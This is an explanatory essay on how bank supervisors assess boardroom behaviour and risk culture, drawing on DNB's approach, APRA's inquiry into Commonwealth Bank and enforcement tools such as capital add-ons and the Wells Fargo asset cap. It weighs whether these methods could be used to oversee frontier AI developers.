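# Behaviour and culture supervision of banks as a model for overseeing AI developers

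## What bank supervisors do and what culture means to them

Behaviour and culture supervision is a type of bank oversight in which officials examine how a bank's leaders make decisions, talk to one another and respond to bad news. It supplements the older work of checking a bank's capital, cash and compliance with rules. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), began this kind of supervision in 2010 and sends organisational psychologists into board meetings. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, ran a public inquiry into the culture of Commonwealth Bank. Other authorities have tried milder versions, and some have recently backed away from the idea.

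The practice matters outside banking because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are similarly hard to oversee. Much of what makes such a company careful or careless happens in meetings that outsiders never see, and its products change faster than legislators can write rules for them. Whether the bank method would work for AI developers, and whether it would work better than the methods nuclear plant inspectors use, depends on what bank supervisors do.

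### Regulation and supervision

Regulation means writing and enforcing general rules, while supervision means overseeing individual firms. Supervisors can demand non-public information and use judgment about when and how to act on it. In *Evolving Bank Supervision* (2024), Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks in the United States, compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. The comparison is apt because a driver can obey every speed limit and still endanger others.

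A team led by an examiner-in-charge follows one bank through examinations, monitoring and regular conversation. When something worries the team, it can raise the point quietly, press harder, or escalate towards formal action. Hsu likens the questioning to investigative journalism and the pressing to diplomacy backed by authority. Work on culture needs this access because published accounts don't show how a board argues. It also needs discretion, since no rule can specify in advance what to do about a board that never argues.

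This work takes skills that are slow to develop. An OCC examiner spends more than five years earning a commission, and the tests include mock meetings in which agency leaders play bankers and directors. Examiners in charge of large banks have worked at the agency for an average of 29 years. A new agency supervising AI companies would have to start without anyone who had comparable experience.

Discretion also has a weakness, which Hsu describes from experience supervising investment banks before 2008. The public notices supervisors only when something has gone wrong, and after a round of criticism they tend to retreat into checklists, which give trivial problems as much attention as important ones. The 2008 crisis also showed that a single on-site team could not cover a global bank, so agencies gave more influence to "horizontal" teams, which compare a particular risk, such as cyber risk,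 across many banks.

Supervision is also hard to evaluate because its successes are invisible. Hsu credits years of supervisory pressure on banks' computer systems for the fact that a faulty patch from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airlines but left bank operations largely unaffected. That may be right, but banks differ from airlines in many ways besides having supervisors, so the comparison is weak evidence.

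### Why some supervisors looked beyond figures and rules

A prudential supervisor is an authority that oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. Traditionally that meant checking a firm's solvency (whether it has enough of its own funds to absorb losses), its liquidity (whether it can pay what falls due) and the internal controls that protect both. American supervisors summarize their assessment in a set of ratings known as CAMELS. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026), through which the US agencies coordinate, lists the six components as capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The management rating involves a judgment about people, while the other five components concern money.

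DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook its staff wrote for supervisors in other countries, explains why the 2008 crisis persuaded them to examine how banks behave as well as their finances and governance. Capital and liquidity requirements had not stopped banks from taking excessive risks. In DNB's view, inadequate governance structures were less of a problem than the way boards and managers behaved within them. Financial ratios also record a loss only after a decision has caused it, whereas supervisors can notice beforehand that a board never challenges its chief executive. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, called weaknesses in risk culture "a root cause" of the crisis.

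The handbook's main example is the Libor scandal, which broke later. Employees at several banks had manipulated Libor, an interest rate used as a reference for mortgages and other products worldwide. Rabobank alone faced fines of €774 million, and it removed the employees it called "rotten apples". DNB's staff thought it would have been more useful to ask whether the bank's leadership, strategy or incentives had made the manipulation possible.

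Calling culture a "root cause" is a strong claim when people made the diagnosis after the event. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of views from people in the field, one participant complains that everyone blames culture when companies collapse and credits it when they do well. Used that way, culture can explain any outcome afterwards but can't help predict one. It is worth examining only if someone can observe it before the outcome is known.

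A second reason to look past the balance sheet was the growth of non-financial risk, meaning risk from operations, compliance and conduct rather than from lending and market losses. Hsu says cyber risk rose on bankers' lists of worries around 2012, at about the time of the big market-manipulation and money-laundering cases. He wanted supervisors to be as skilled at dealing with non-financial risks as with financial ones.

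Two years later Hsu's old agency, the OCC, took the opposite position in a joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) directs examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process, documentation and other non-financial matters. Opponents of the rule pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulations could not keep pace with banks' products, and argued that poor policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience.

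The two camps draw different lessons from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors fled in March 2023 because of weaknesses in its financial position. The OCC and FDIC conclude that supervisors should concentrate on financial risk. Mirea Raaijmakers, in *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture*, points instead to the eight months the bank spent without a chief risk officer as evidence of overconfidence. Raaijmakers used to lead DNB's culture programme and so is hardly a neutral judge. The two readings are compatible, since people chose the financial position that frightened the depositors. The remaining dispute is over which problem a supervisor could have caught sooner and acted on.

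Bank supervisors themselves disagree about culture supervision, the proposed model for AI, and for now the view that supervision should focus on financial risk is gaining ground. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC announced final revisions to CAMELS that focus the ratings on risks material to a bank's financial condition. The law firm Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) explains that the May draft aimed to narrow the management component and reduce its influence on the overall rating. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) plans to replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture with a report confined to good practices.

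### Behaviour, culture, risk culture and safety culture

Part of the disagreement is over what "culture" means. One participant in the Starling Insights collection calls culture "a woolly mammoth". Another has stopped using the term and talks about incentives instead, on the view that incentives drive behaviour, behaviour sets social norms, and culture is just the name for those norms taken together. A third worries that supervisors who describe culture in words like "integrity" and "inclusivity" appear to be imposing values and lose legitimacy.

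DNB's definitions are the most usable here because they start with what an observer can record. *Behaviour* is whatever people do that others can perceive. A supervisor has to separate behaviour, such as someone running down the street, from interpretation, such as the idea that the runner is hurrying to the subway.

DNB follows Edgar Schein, who defined *culture* as a pattern of shared basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems, and that worked well enough for the group to regard them as valid and teach them to newcomers. DNB therefore puts two layers beneath visible behaviour. One is group dynamics, the patterns of interaction within and between groups. The other is mindset, the deeply held and often unconscious beliefs that guide both behaviour and group dynamics.

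Schein's definition implies that a harmful culture may well be an old solution to a problem the institution no longer has. DNB describes an institution whose service-centre staff had always dealt with intermediaries, using detailed protocols and checklists. Then a new strategy put the same staff in charge of customers' complaints. Relying on checklists had been sensible for years, but now it threatened the strategy, even though nobody there had become careless or dishonest.

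*Risk culture* is a narrower term for the shared norms and habits that shape how people in a firm notice, discuss and act on risk. It has no single agreed definition either. According to the trade magazine Risk, the FSB acknowledged this in its 2014 guidance and pointed to wording similar to the definition above from a 2009 industry report. *Safety culture* is the corresponding term in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, where the risk is physical harm.

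Suppose a bank requires anyone who finds a serious error in a risk model to report it to the risk committee within a day. An analyst finds one and mentions it to a manager, who suggests waiting until the quarter closes, and neither of them tells the committee. The rule is part of regulation or the bank's own policy, and there is nothing wrong with it. The behaviour is the conversation and the failure to report. The culture is whatever made silence seem normal to both of them, perhaps a belief, learned from watching what happened to a colleague, that people who report bad news get blamed for it. That belief is part of the bank's risk culture because it affects how staff handle risk. The bank's habits about dress or office hours are also culture, but not risk culture. If the same belief kept staff at a nuclear reactor from reporting a faulty valve, it would be part of the reactor's safety culture.

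An inspector who checks only for compliance might find a sound escalation policy and an empty log of reports. The log would be empty whether there was no bad news or nobody reported it.

### Four ways of looking

How a supervisor might tell those two possibilities apart depends on where it works and what it examines, and Raaijmakers sorts existing approaches along these two lines. Off-site work relies on reports, data and questionnaires sent to the supervisor's office, while on-site work takes the supervisor into the firm. Formal drivers of behaviour are those a firm puts in writing, such as reporting lines, job descriptions and bonus schemes. Informal drivers are the unwritten rules: relationships, beliefs, and what people see their close colleagues get away with.

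| | Formal drivers | Informal drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-site** | "Detecting": adding certain risk behaviours to the data that feed a firm's risk profile | "Mixed": industry-wide surveys, self-assessments |
| **On-site** | "Selective": reviewing governance, roles and pay inside the firm | "Intensive": interviews, focus groups, board observation |

Accountability regimes make named executives answerable for particular duties. They fall under both formal categories of supervision, on-site and off-site, because supervisors can collect the evidence for them either way.

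In the invented bank, a supervisor reviewing formal drivers off-site would read the escalation policy and find it satisfactory. A supervisor reviewing those drivers on-site might discover that the manager's bonus depended on the quarter's results, which is a useful clue. A survey like those the UK's Financial Services Culture Board has run across the industry could ask staff whether they feel safe speaking up. It reaches thousands of people cheaply, but frightened staff may not answer honestly. A self-assessment, which APRA has required of firms, has a similar flaw, because if staff do not report bad news to their superiors, it may not reach the people who write the assessment.

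Board observation, in which a supervisor sits in on a meeting to record how members interact, falls in the "intensive" category, of which DNB's method is the leading example. The supervisor could watch what happens when a director asks an awkward question, then interview the analyst separately. This approach requires staff time and specialist skill, and it is quite intrusive.

According to Raaijmakers, most supervisory activity deals with the formal side, and much of it is off-site. Raaijmakers thinks this is a mistake because informal influences are much stronger and almost impossible to assess from documents alone. But Raaijmakers also accepts that, legally, a supervisor should not take regulatory measures based solely on qualitative evidence about informal influences. The method best suited to assessing these influences therefore produces the evidence that is hardest to act on, and an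 AI supervisor that adopted it would face the same difficulty.

### The argument for transfer

The case for using this practice on frontier AI developers depends on six premises. They are largely independent, so someone could agree that culture matters a lot and still reject the proposal because examinations work too slowly or because nobody has the power to carry them out.

1. **Culture contributes to serious failures.** DNB cites a 2011 survey of 55 papers, most of which found a link between corporate culture and company performance. Ordinary performance is some distance from catastrophe, however, and the influence also runs the other way, from success to culture.

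2. **Outsiders can detect a bad culture.** They have to do so before the failure. DNB treats this as a working assumption, while participants in the Starling Insights collection observe that supervisors typically explore culture only afterwards, when they are looking for causes.

3. **Detection leads to change.** DNB identifies the risk and expects the board to deal with it; it does not redesign the firm's culture itself. The premise therefore depends on leaders who are willing to act on the finding, or whom the supervisor can compel.

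4. **Change comes fast enough.** DNB concedes that cultural change is complex and does not come overnight. A bank may have years to spare. A company whose main product changes several times a year may not.

5. **AI developers resemble banks in the ways that matter.** Both have small groups at the top who take consequential decisions under competitive pressure. But a bank supervisor can set an impression of the boardroom beside capital and liquidity figures that the whole industry reports, and an AI supervisor would need something to put in their place.

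6. **Someone has the authority to act.** DNB relies on a Dutch statute that requires banks to keep their operations controlled and sound. Even with laws of that sort behind it, the ECB faces the complaint that it oversteps its mandate by supervising culture and attending board meetings, as the law firm Allen & Overy's *Culture matters* reports. An overseer of AI developers would need a legal basis for entering the room, and another for insisting that something change afterwards.

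## Australia's inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

APRA investigated Commonwealth Bank after a string of scandals and published its findings, whereas DNB examines boards before problems are visible and gives them its findings in confidence. Commonwealth Bank was Australia's largest financial institution and ranked first on many financial measures. When APRA announced the inquiry on 28 August 2017, its chairman, Wayne Byres, described the bank as well capitalised and financially sound. A supervisor who looked only at capital and liquidity would have found little wrong.

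### The incidents and the panel

The bank's problems went back to 2008, when it mis-sold margin loans to retail customers investing in products that the advisory firm Storm Financial recommended. Misconduct by the bank's own financial advisers came to light next, and then a practice of charging customers for advice they never received. In 2016 journalists reported that CommInsure, the bank's insurance subsidiary, was using an outdated definition of a heart attack. In 2017 AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering laws, took the bank to court.

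APRA appointed a panel of three on 8 September. Its members were John Laker, who had chaired APRA for eleven years until 2014; Jillian Broadbent, a company director who had served on the Reserve Bank's board; and Graeme Samuel, a professor who had chaired the competition regulator. The bank paid for the investigation. According to APRA (2018), the investigation began in October, and APRA released the final report on 1 May 2018.

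The panel was more independent of the bank than of APRA. APRA staff worked on the inquiry full time alongside consultants from Oliver Wyman, and the five years under examination included the end of Laker's own term as APRA's chairman. The terms of reference covered the bank's failings but not how well APRA had supervised it.

### How the panel gathered evidence

In *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) studied the bank's risk culture by comparing what staff told them with the bank's records.

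The bank handed over more than 10,000 documents, including board papers, committee minutes, audit reports and emails. The panel and its team held over 90 interviews. The three panel members interviewed 15 current and former directors, chief executives and other top executives, and the team interviewed more than 75 senior staff. Eleven interviews with members of the Executive Committee, the bank's top management group, covered topics such as how the group handled conflict and made decisions. The team also ran eleven confidential focus groups with about 110 randomly selected managers and sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 staff, of whom around 6,000 replied.

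Case studies of recent incidents showed how decisions had been made in practice, and Oliver Wyman's experts supplied comparisons with other banks. The comparisons helped the panel support general impressions, such as that an audit committee seemed passive, with specific evidence. At other banks, a manager whose department gets the worst audit rating has to explain it to the committee in person, but this did not routinely happen at Commonwealth Bank. The panel usually referred to the other banks only as "peers", so outsiders can't easily check the comparisons.

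The survey alone would have made the bank look rather good. Over 90% of respondents agreed that the bank had clearly explained their responsibilities for risk, and managers in the focus groups said it felt safe to raise problems. But far fewer staff agreed that senior leaders "mean what they say". Confidence that the bank would protect someone who reported misconduct fell with rank, from 95% among executive general managers to 68% among middle managers.

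According to Commonwealth Bank's records, by October 2017 managers had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of the open high-rated issues from the previous five years' unsatisfactory audits. The average time to resolve serious issues had risen from 200 to 275 days over three years.

Commonwealth Bank's staff reported many problems, unlike staff at the invented bank described earlier, who kept quiet and left the log of reports empty. The chief executive had promoted a campaign called SpeakUP from 2014, and staff logged so many issues that some found the system "overwhelming". They had learned that they were welcome to raise problems but shouldn't expect anyone to fix them soon. A supervisor who treats willingness to speak up as the main sign of a healthy culture could have rated the bank's culture highly.

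The panel did not list board observation among its activities. It reconstructed meetings from minutes and participants' memories. Some participants recalled that the chair of the risk committee and the chief risk officer worked together so closely that others thought the real meeting had already taken place. An observer in the room might have noticed that everyone else was quiet, but not learned why.

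The panel's work depended on written records. Banks keep minutes, employ internal auditors and run board committees partly because regulators require them to. A similar panel at an AI developer that kept fewer records would have to rely much more on interviews.

### How success "dulled the senses"

The panel's central conclusion was that "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution". Because the bank kept outperforming its rivals, its leaders came to believe that it was well run and naturally cautious. Its non-financial risks had damaged its reputation but never caused a large loss, so the accounts contained no evidence against this belief.

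The information that reached the board made this worse. Directors saw customer satisfaction scores but no figures on complaints. The bank had led the major Australian banks on satisfaction since July 2015, but an average score can be high even when thousands of customers are treated badly. Customers had lodged nearly 886,000 complaints in the year before a 2015 board paper, and the bank had reviewed only 3.4% of them for signs of a wider problem.

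Laker and colleagues described the resulting culture as complacent, insular and slow to act on risks until they had become obvious. They also criticised how collegial it was. People trusted their colleagues and assumed good intentions, but they also challenged each other less and excused poor results too readily. The panel found "chronic ease" at Commonwealth Bank, in contrast to "chronic unease", a term used in safety work in other industries for constant alertness to what might go wrong.

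The bank's funding process had the same effect. It funded risk and compliance projects ahead of growth projects, but generally only after someone had rated the underlying issue as high. Issues usually got that rating after an adverse finding from an auditor or from APRA. One interviewee called APRA's letters "ammunition", without which a business unit would not have approved the spending. Supervision therefore gave more influence to people inside the bank who wanted to fix problems, but it also gave managers a reason to wait for the supervisor.

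It is harder to establish that success caused the complacency, because the panel studied only one bank, already knew the outcome, and was looking for an explanation. Still, APRA had recognised much of the problem earlier. In December 2015 it reviewed the bank's management of operational risk and concluded that the bank was "not effectively identifying, escalating, and addressing significant operational risks". The same month Byres told the board that the bank was "bureaucratic and arrogant". Management accepted several of the specific gaps but rejected the broader conclusion. The board then paid more attention to overdue issues, but some of the gaps were still open when the panel reported.

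Regulators told the panel that this was typical. The bank sometimes refused to act until it heard why the law required it to. That attitude is a serious obstacle to supervision, which relies on raising concerns before anyone has broken a rule.

### One failure, from the first audit to the courtroom

The money-laundering case shows how these habits worked together. In 2013 the bank's internal auditors gave its anti-money-laundering controls a Red report, the grade for the most serious weaknesses. Staff began fixing the problems and marking them as closed. When the auditors checked in December 2014, they found that staff had closed four out of five issues without fully dealing with the risk. The auditors issued another Red report in 2015 and attributed the lack of progress to "a lack of ownership".

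On paper, each business unit owned the risks it created, and a separate risk function set standards and challenged the units. But the risk function ran the project to comply with money-laundering law, and at least one top executive told the panel that the risk function was also responsible for complying. The panel also found an email exchange in which an executive doubted that a colleague had felt accountable for money laundering in a particular unit "all those years", and was told in reply that the accountability had been the executive's own.

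Several heads of business units worried about weaknesses in their own areas between 2014 and 2016, and some told the risk function. But they had little reason to address these weaknesses together. The Executive Committee on which they sat had no power to make decisions. Members described it as an "advisory panel" to the chief executive, and they tended not to raise concerns about each other's units. The committee did not respond collectively to the money-laundering problem until March 2016, about three years after the auditors' first warning.

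The board was no quicker to act. Its audit committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015, but most members did not routinely receive such reports or ask for them, and relied on a summary from the chair and the internal auditors. The committee did not formally refer the matter to the board's risk committee, and risk committee members who were not also on the audit committee later did not remember receiving the reports. The risk committee's papers did not show money-laundering compliance as the bank's top operational risk until November 2016. Directors and senior managers nonetheless told the panel that the bank's governance was very effective, and some called the audit committee "slick" and "world class".

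The bank also missed a chance to spend more in 2015, when the chief executive asked the risk and audit functions whether any serious exposure needed extra funding. They listed money laundering among the areas where management could seek more assurance, but described no additional work as critical, and the board did not change the budget.

By September 2016 the auditors were reporting that significant issues from 2013 and 2015 remained unaddressed. Two months later, the management committee that decided whether to reduce bonuses considered the bank's failure to send certain transaction reports to AUSTRAC. It couldn't work out whom to hold responsible, because the executives in charge of the deposit machines involved had left and the records of their decisions were sparse. The committee proposed to reinforce accountability in future. In June 2017 a paper finally made clear to the business units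 that they were responsible for the risk. Shortly afterwards AUSTRAC began its case.

The panel found no systematic concealment, though in a few cases managers gave board committees mostly the good news. The warnings were in writing and quite blunt, but at each stage people could assume that someone else was dealing with them.

The same weakness appeared in the sale of credit card insurance. In April 2015 internal auditors found that the bank had sold cover to about 64,000 customers who were unemployed when they applied for a card and so could not claim the unemployment benefit. Branch and telephone staff started asking customers whether they had a job, but online buyers got only a line of fine print. Management told the audit committee in February 2016 that the issue was closed. Meanwhile, the business units that issued and sold the insurance disagreed about what to do, and the Executive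 Committee did not settle the matter. In August 2017 the conduct regulator, ASIC, announced that 65,000 customers would get refunds of more than A$10 million in total. The bank did not announce that it would stop selling the insurance until March 2018.

Any description of a large bank's culture is something of an average, and not every part of the group behaved like this. After a risk failure at ASB, its New Zealand subsidiary, the manager responsible lost their entire bonus, and ASB's chief executive, finance chief and risk chief also took cuts.

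### The 35 recommendations

The panel made 35 recommendations, and the bank accepted them all.

| Subject | Number | What the panel wanted, for example |
|---|---:|---|
| Board and senior management | 8 | Managers answer to the audit committee for serious issues; a new executive committee oversees non-financial risk |
| Risk management and compliance | 7 | Business units take ownership of their risks; the head of compliance gets direct access to the board |
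| Overdue issues, complaints and regulators | 4 | The board sees complaints data; senior leaders stop tolerating late fixes |
| Investment and treatment of customers | 2 | The bank spends on risk before issues become severe; leaders ask "should we?" as well as "can we?" |
| Accountability and pay | 5 | Executives lose pay, individually and together, for poor risk outcomes |
| Culture and leadership | 4 | Leaders reflect on mistakes and accept challenge |
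| Carrying out the changes | 5 | Senior leaders run the programme themselves; outsiders review it |

Only four of the recommendations come under culture, although the panel thought cultural factors lay "at the heart" of the bank's shortcomings. Most of the rest concern committees, reporting lines and pay, which Raaijmakers would class as formal drivers of behaviour. The panel mostly recommended changes to written arrangements, even though it had used evidence about unwritten habits to identify the bank's problems.

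That is probably sensible. A board can make managers explain a missed deadline in person and cut their bonuses if the explanation is poor, but it can't order them to feel uneasy. Formal changes are also easier to check, whereas it is hard to say what would count as completing the recommendation that senior leaders reinforce "self-reflection".

A firm risks changing its written policies without changing how its staff work. Something like this had already happened at Commonwealth Bank, which began dividing responsibility for risk among business units, the risk function and auditors as early as 2010 and was still trying to make the division work when the panel began its inquiry. The panel therefore asked for independent review of the new programme and for proof that it had changed daily work.

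### Capital, milestones and the slow release

On the day it published the report, APRA accepted an enforceable undertaking from the bank, a written promise that a court can enforce, and imposed a capital add-on of A$1 billion until the bank had dealt with the recommendations. According to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA to implement all recommendations of APRA’s Prudential Inquiry*, the undertaking gave the bank 60 days to agree with APRA on a remedial action plan that named the executives accountable for each part. An independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months. The bank also had to tell APRA by 30 June 2018 how the findings had affected the pay of current and former executives.

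Unlike a fine, the add-on left the money in the bank. Under APRA's rules, A$1 billion of extra operational risk capital counted as A$12.5 billion of additional risk-weighted assets, which raised the bank's total from A$440.8 billion to A$453.3 billion. With core capital of A$45.9 billion, the bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets fell from 10.4% to 10.1%, a noticeable drop but hardly a dangerous one for a bank of that size.

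APRA endorsed the bank's plan on 29 June 2018, and the consultancy Promontory became the independent reviewer. The bank tied 20–30% of every senior leader's performance measures, from general manager upwards, to delivering that year's milestones (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). Commonwealth Bank (2020) reported that Promontory had closed 116 of the plan's 176 milestones by June 2020.

APRA cut the add-on to A$500 million on 20 November 2020 (APRA, 2020). Its staff had done their own checks and agreed with Promontory that the bank had made significant progress, but thought much work remained before the improvements took hold across the whole group. Promontory's thirteenth report recorded the completion of the plan on 30 September 2021. APRA kept the rest of the add-on in place for another year while it checked whether the changes would last, then removed it on 30 September 2022 (APRA, 2022). By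 then the bank had carried at least part of the add-on for four years and five months.

Banking Day's *CBA completes remedial action plan* reports that the consultancy Promontory called the programme one of the most comprehensive reforms of corporate culture in recent Australian memory, and said many readers of the inquiry would have been "deeply sceptical" of such results. Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) concludes that the bank has sustained the outcomes and shows no evidence of the old cultural traits. For the review, Promontory's staff met people from the bank over several weeks and observed some of its non-financial risk committees. They warned that strong profits could make the bank less attentive again.

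The bank commissioned the 2026 review voluntarily, and Promontory was in effect judging whether work it had certified had lasted. Promontory relied on information from the bank and did not estimate what would have happened without the programme. The bank had also already replaced its chief risk officer in 2016 and its chair in 2017, before the inquiry began. The review is therefore useful evidence of what changed inside the bank, but weaker evidence of what APRA's intervention caused.

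### From one bank to the rest of the industry

In June 2018 APRA wrote to the boards of 36 of the country's largest banks, insurers and pension funds, asking them to judge whether they had the same weaknesses. It did not repeat the inquiry at every bank. APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture*, published the following year, showed that Commonwealth Bank's problems were "not unique".

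If less profitable firms had similar weaknesses, the exceptional success that the panel pointed to can't be the whole cause. Perhaps the entire industry had become complacent after 27 years of uninterrupted economic growth in Australia. Or perhaps large financial firms struggle to manage non-financial risk whether or not they are doing well.

The self-assessments also showed the limits of asking firms to assess themselves. Banking Day's *Slender insight on APRA unease over Australian banks* reports that APRA found most institutions had met its expectations for depth and challenge, but only a few had identified anything new. Louise Petschler, of the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes APRA's complaint that some treated the task as an "exercise for APRA". APRA also doubted that firms always understood what had caused the problems they found, and without that understanding their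 remedies might not work. These results are unsurprising, given that Commonwealth Bank's board had assessed itself every year and repeatedly concluded that its audit committee functioned well.

APRA later began to survey staff directly about risk culture, which allows it to compare firms. It also used the self-assessments as grounds for action. In July 2019 it imposed capital add-ons of A$500 million each on Westpac, ANZ and NAB, the other three big banks, according to Capital Brief's *APRA removes Westpac's $500m capital overlay after risk management overhaul*. A firm that admitted its weaknesses could therefore face a higher capital requirement, which might make the next round of self-assessments less frank.

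| Bank | Add-on | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | A$1 billion in May 2018 | APRA released half in November 2020 and the rest in September 2022 |
| Westpac | A$500 million in July 2019, doubled that December | APRA released half in July 2024 and later the rest |
| NAB | A$500 million in July 2019 | APRA later released all of it |
| ANZ | A$500 million in July 2019 | APRA raised it to A$750 million in August 2024 and A$1 billion in April 2025 |

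ANZ had completed a self-assessment and carried extra capital for years, but on 3 April 2025 APRA raised the capital add-on again and accepted a court enforceable undertaking over the bank's non-financial risk management and risk culture (APRA 2025). APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, called ANZ financially sound but described its problems with non-financial risk as "persistent and prevalent across the bank" (quoted in Starling Insights). FST Media reports that APRA's long-standing concerns included a "reactive risk culture", much the same fault that the panel had found at Commonwealth Bank seven years earlier.

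ANZ's board had commissioned its own review of culture and risk governance from Oliver Wyman, which had helped staff the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, and the bank accepted all the recommendations. APRA approved ANZ's remediation plan on 7 November 2025 (ANZ, 2025). By April 2026 the bank was publishing progress reports from Promontory, which had reviewed Commonwealth Bank's programme. Only a few firms seem to do this work, and they depend on large banks for business, which is a reason for some caution about their independence even if each report is sound.

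### Public and confidential examinations

APRA's inquiry produced a public report, so anyone can read the auditors' warnings, follow what the bank's committees did with them and decide whether the panel's conclusions are fair. DNB's confidential work doesn't allow this. Other boards could use the report too. APRA asked 36 institutions whether they resembled Commonwealth Bank, which would have been difficult if only that bank's directors had seen the findings.

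But publishing the findings works better after a scandal than before one. In 2017 the bank badly needed to regain public trust, and it cooperated fully. A bank with no visible problem would have much less reason to hand over 10,000 documents for a public report that might damage its reputation. Even this inquiry depended on private conversations, since the team kept the focus groups confidential and anonymised the culture interviews with top executives. If managers expected a public report every few years, they would probably learn to give safe answers.

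Hindsight also made the panel's job easier. It knew that the money laundering problems had ended in court, so it could pick out the relevant Red reports and follow them through the committees. A supervisor working in 2014 would have seen those reports among many other problems, most of which never became scandals. DNB's supervisors face that uncertainty because they try to prevent failures, and they will sometimes worry about things that would have turned out fine.

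However, APRA had also acted early, in a confidential review of December 2015 whose main conclusion was close to the one the panel published in 2018. The bank's management felt able to dispute that conclusion at the time. Two and a half years later, the criticism was public, AUSTRAC had taken the bank to court, and A$1 billion of capital depended on the bank's response.

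## What supervisors can do with a finding about culture

A supervisor who thinks a board is complacent can start by telling the directors so. Whether they listen depends partly on what the supervisor could do next, as Commonwealth Bank's changing response to APRA suggests.

### The ladder of powers

Bank supervisors can take measures ranging from a private conversation to closing the bank. They do not have to use these measures in order, and the legal details vary by country.

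| Measure | Effect on the bank | A real use |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Directors hear the criticism and decide what to do | APRA's chairman criticised Commonwealth Bank to its board in 2015 |
| Formal finding | The bank must correct the problem | Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed in March 2023 |
| Lower management rating | A worse confidential score, which can restrict expansion | The Federal Reserve rated governance and controls at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company as deficient in August 2022 |
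| Personal accountability | A named manager faces a penalty | UK regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays in 2018 |
| Higher capital | The bank must hold more of its own funds | APRA imposed the A$1 billion add-on on Commonwealth Bank in 2018 |
| Limit on growth | The bank can't expand until it fixes the problem | The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets from 2018 to 2025 |
| Removal of managers or directors | The people in charge lose their posts | The Federal Reserve required Wells Fargo to replace three directors |
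| Loss of licence | The business closes | Singapore shut BSI Bank in 2016, citing money-laundering breaches, poor management oversight and gross misconduct by staff |

For much of American history, supervisors had little between the top and the bottom of this ladder. In the decades after 1863, according to former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), the OCC could close a national bank that broke the banking statute but had almost no milder penalty. An examiner who saw imprudent lending could demand a change, but the bank could safely refuse if it had broken no law. Even when a bank had broken the law, the OCC sometimes held back because closing it would reduce credit to local households and businesses. In 1966, Congress gave the banking agencies the power to remove bank officials and to order banks to stop unsafe practices. It added the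 power to impose fines in 1978.

The threat to close a bank is still hard to use. BSI was a small merchant bank, but nobody would have believed a threat to close Wells Fargo, which had nearly $2 trillion in assets. An AI overseer whose only power was to ban a developer's models would be in much the same position as the early OCC. The outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies by agreement can't compel any changes.

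### Holding named people responsible

Commonwealth Bank's managers could not work out who was responsible for the missing transaction reports when they tried to decide whose bonus to cut. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, is meant to settle that question in advance. Anyone taking a senior role at a bank needs regulators' approval, and the bank must give that person a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank later breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

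In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior appointment. Two years later the UK's conduct and prudential regulators fined him a total of £642,430, the first penalty under the regime, but he kept his job. The regulators had to show that Staley had acted without due skill, care and diligence. They did not have to prove anything about the culture of Barclays, even though a chief executive's search for a whistleblower could quickly teach staff to keep quiet.

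Australia introduced a similar regime for its largest banks in July 2018. Personal accountability gives managers a strong reason to fix the problems they know about, but it may also give them a reason not to learn about others, or at least not in writing. That makes it awkward to combine with a method that relies on people talking freely.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

Employees at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) notes that the bank also had to replace three directors. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the punishment unprecedented.

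The cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025, after both it and an outside party had reviewed the bank's improvements. The rest of the order stayed in force until the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it on 5 March 2026. By then the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that the new arrangements worked in practice.

A growth limit puts more sustained pressure on a bank than a fine, which the bank pays once and can treat as a cost of doing business. The limit costs the bank more each year that competitors expand, and the bank can end it only by satisfying the supervisor. It also stops a badly run bank from getting bigger in the meantime. Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2018, making roughly this point.

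But a cap on a bank's size doesn't restrict how it treats people. In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats, Representative Maxine Waters and Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a January 2025 securities case against two Wells Fargo advisory firms as part of a continuing record of misconduct. They wanted the Federal Reserve to break up the bank, and said its vote to lift the cap looked like "a rubber stamp". Further misconduct doesn't prove that the programme achieved nothing, since any bank that size will have some. Still, if critics can make this argument after seven years of pressure, supervisors can't expect quick or obvious results from a growth limit.

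### Is a judgment about culture too subjective to enforce?

Two examiners could watch the same board meeting, and one might see colleagues who trust each other while the other sees directors who never challenge the chief executive. If an examiner can stop a bank from growing on the basis of that judgement, the bank's ability to grow may depend on which examiner the agency sends.

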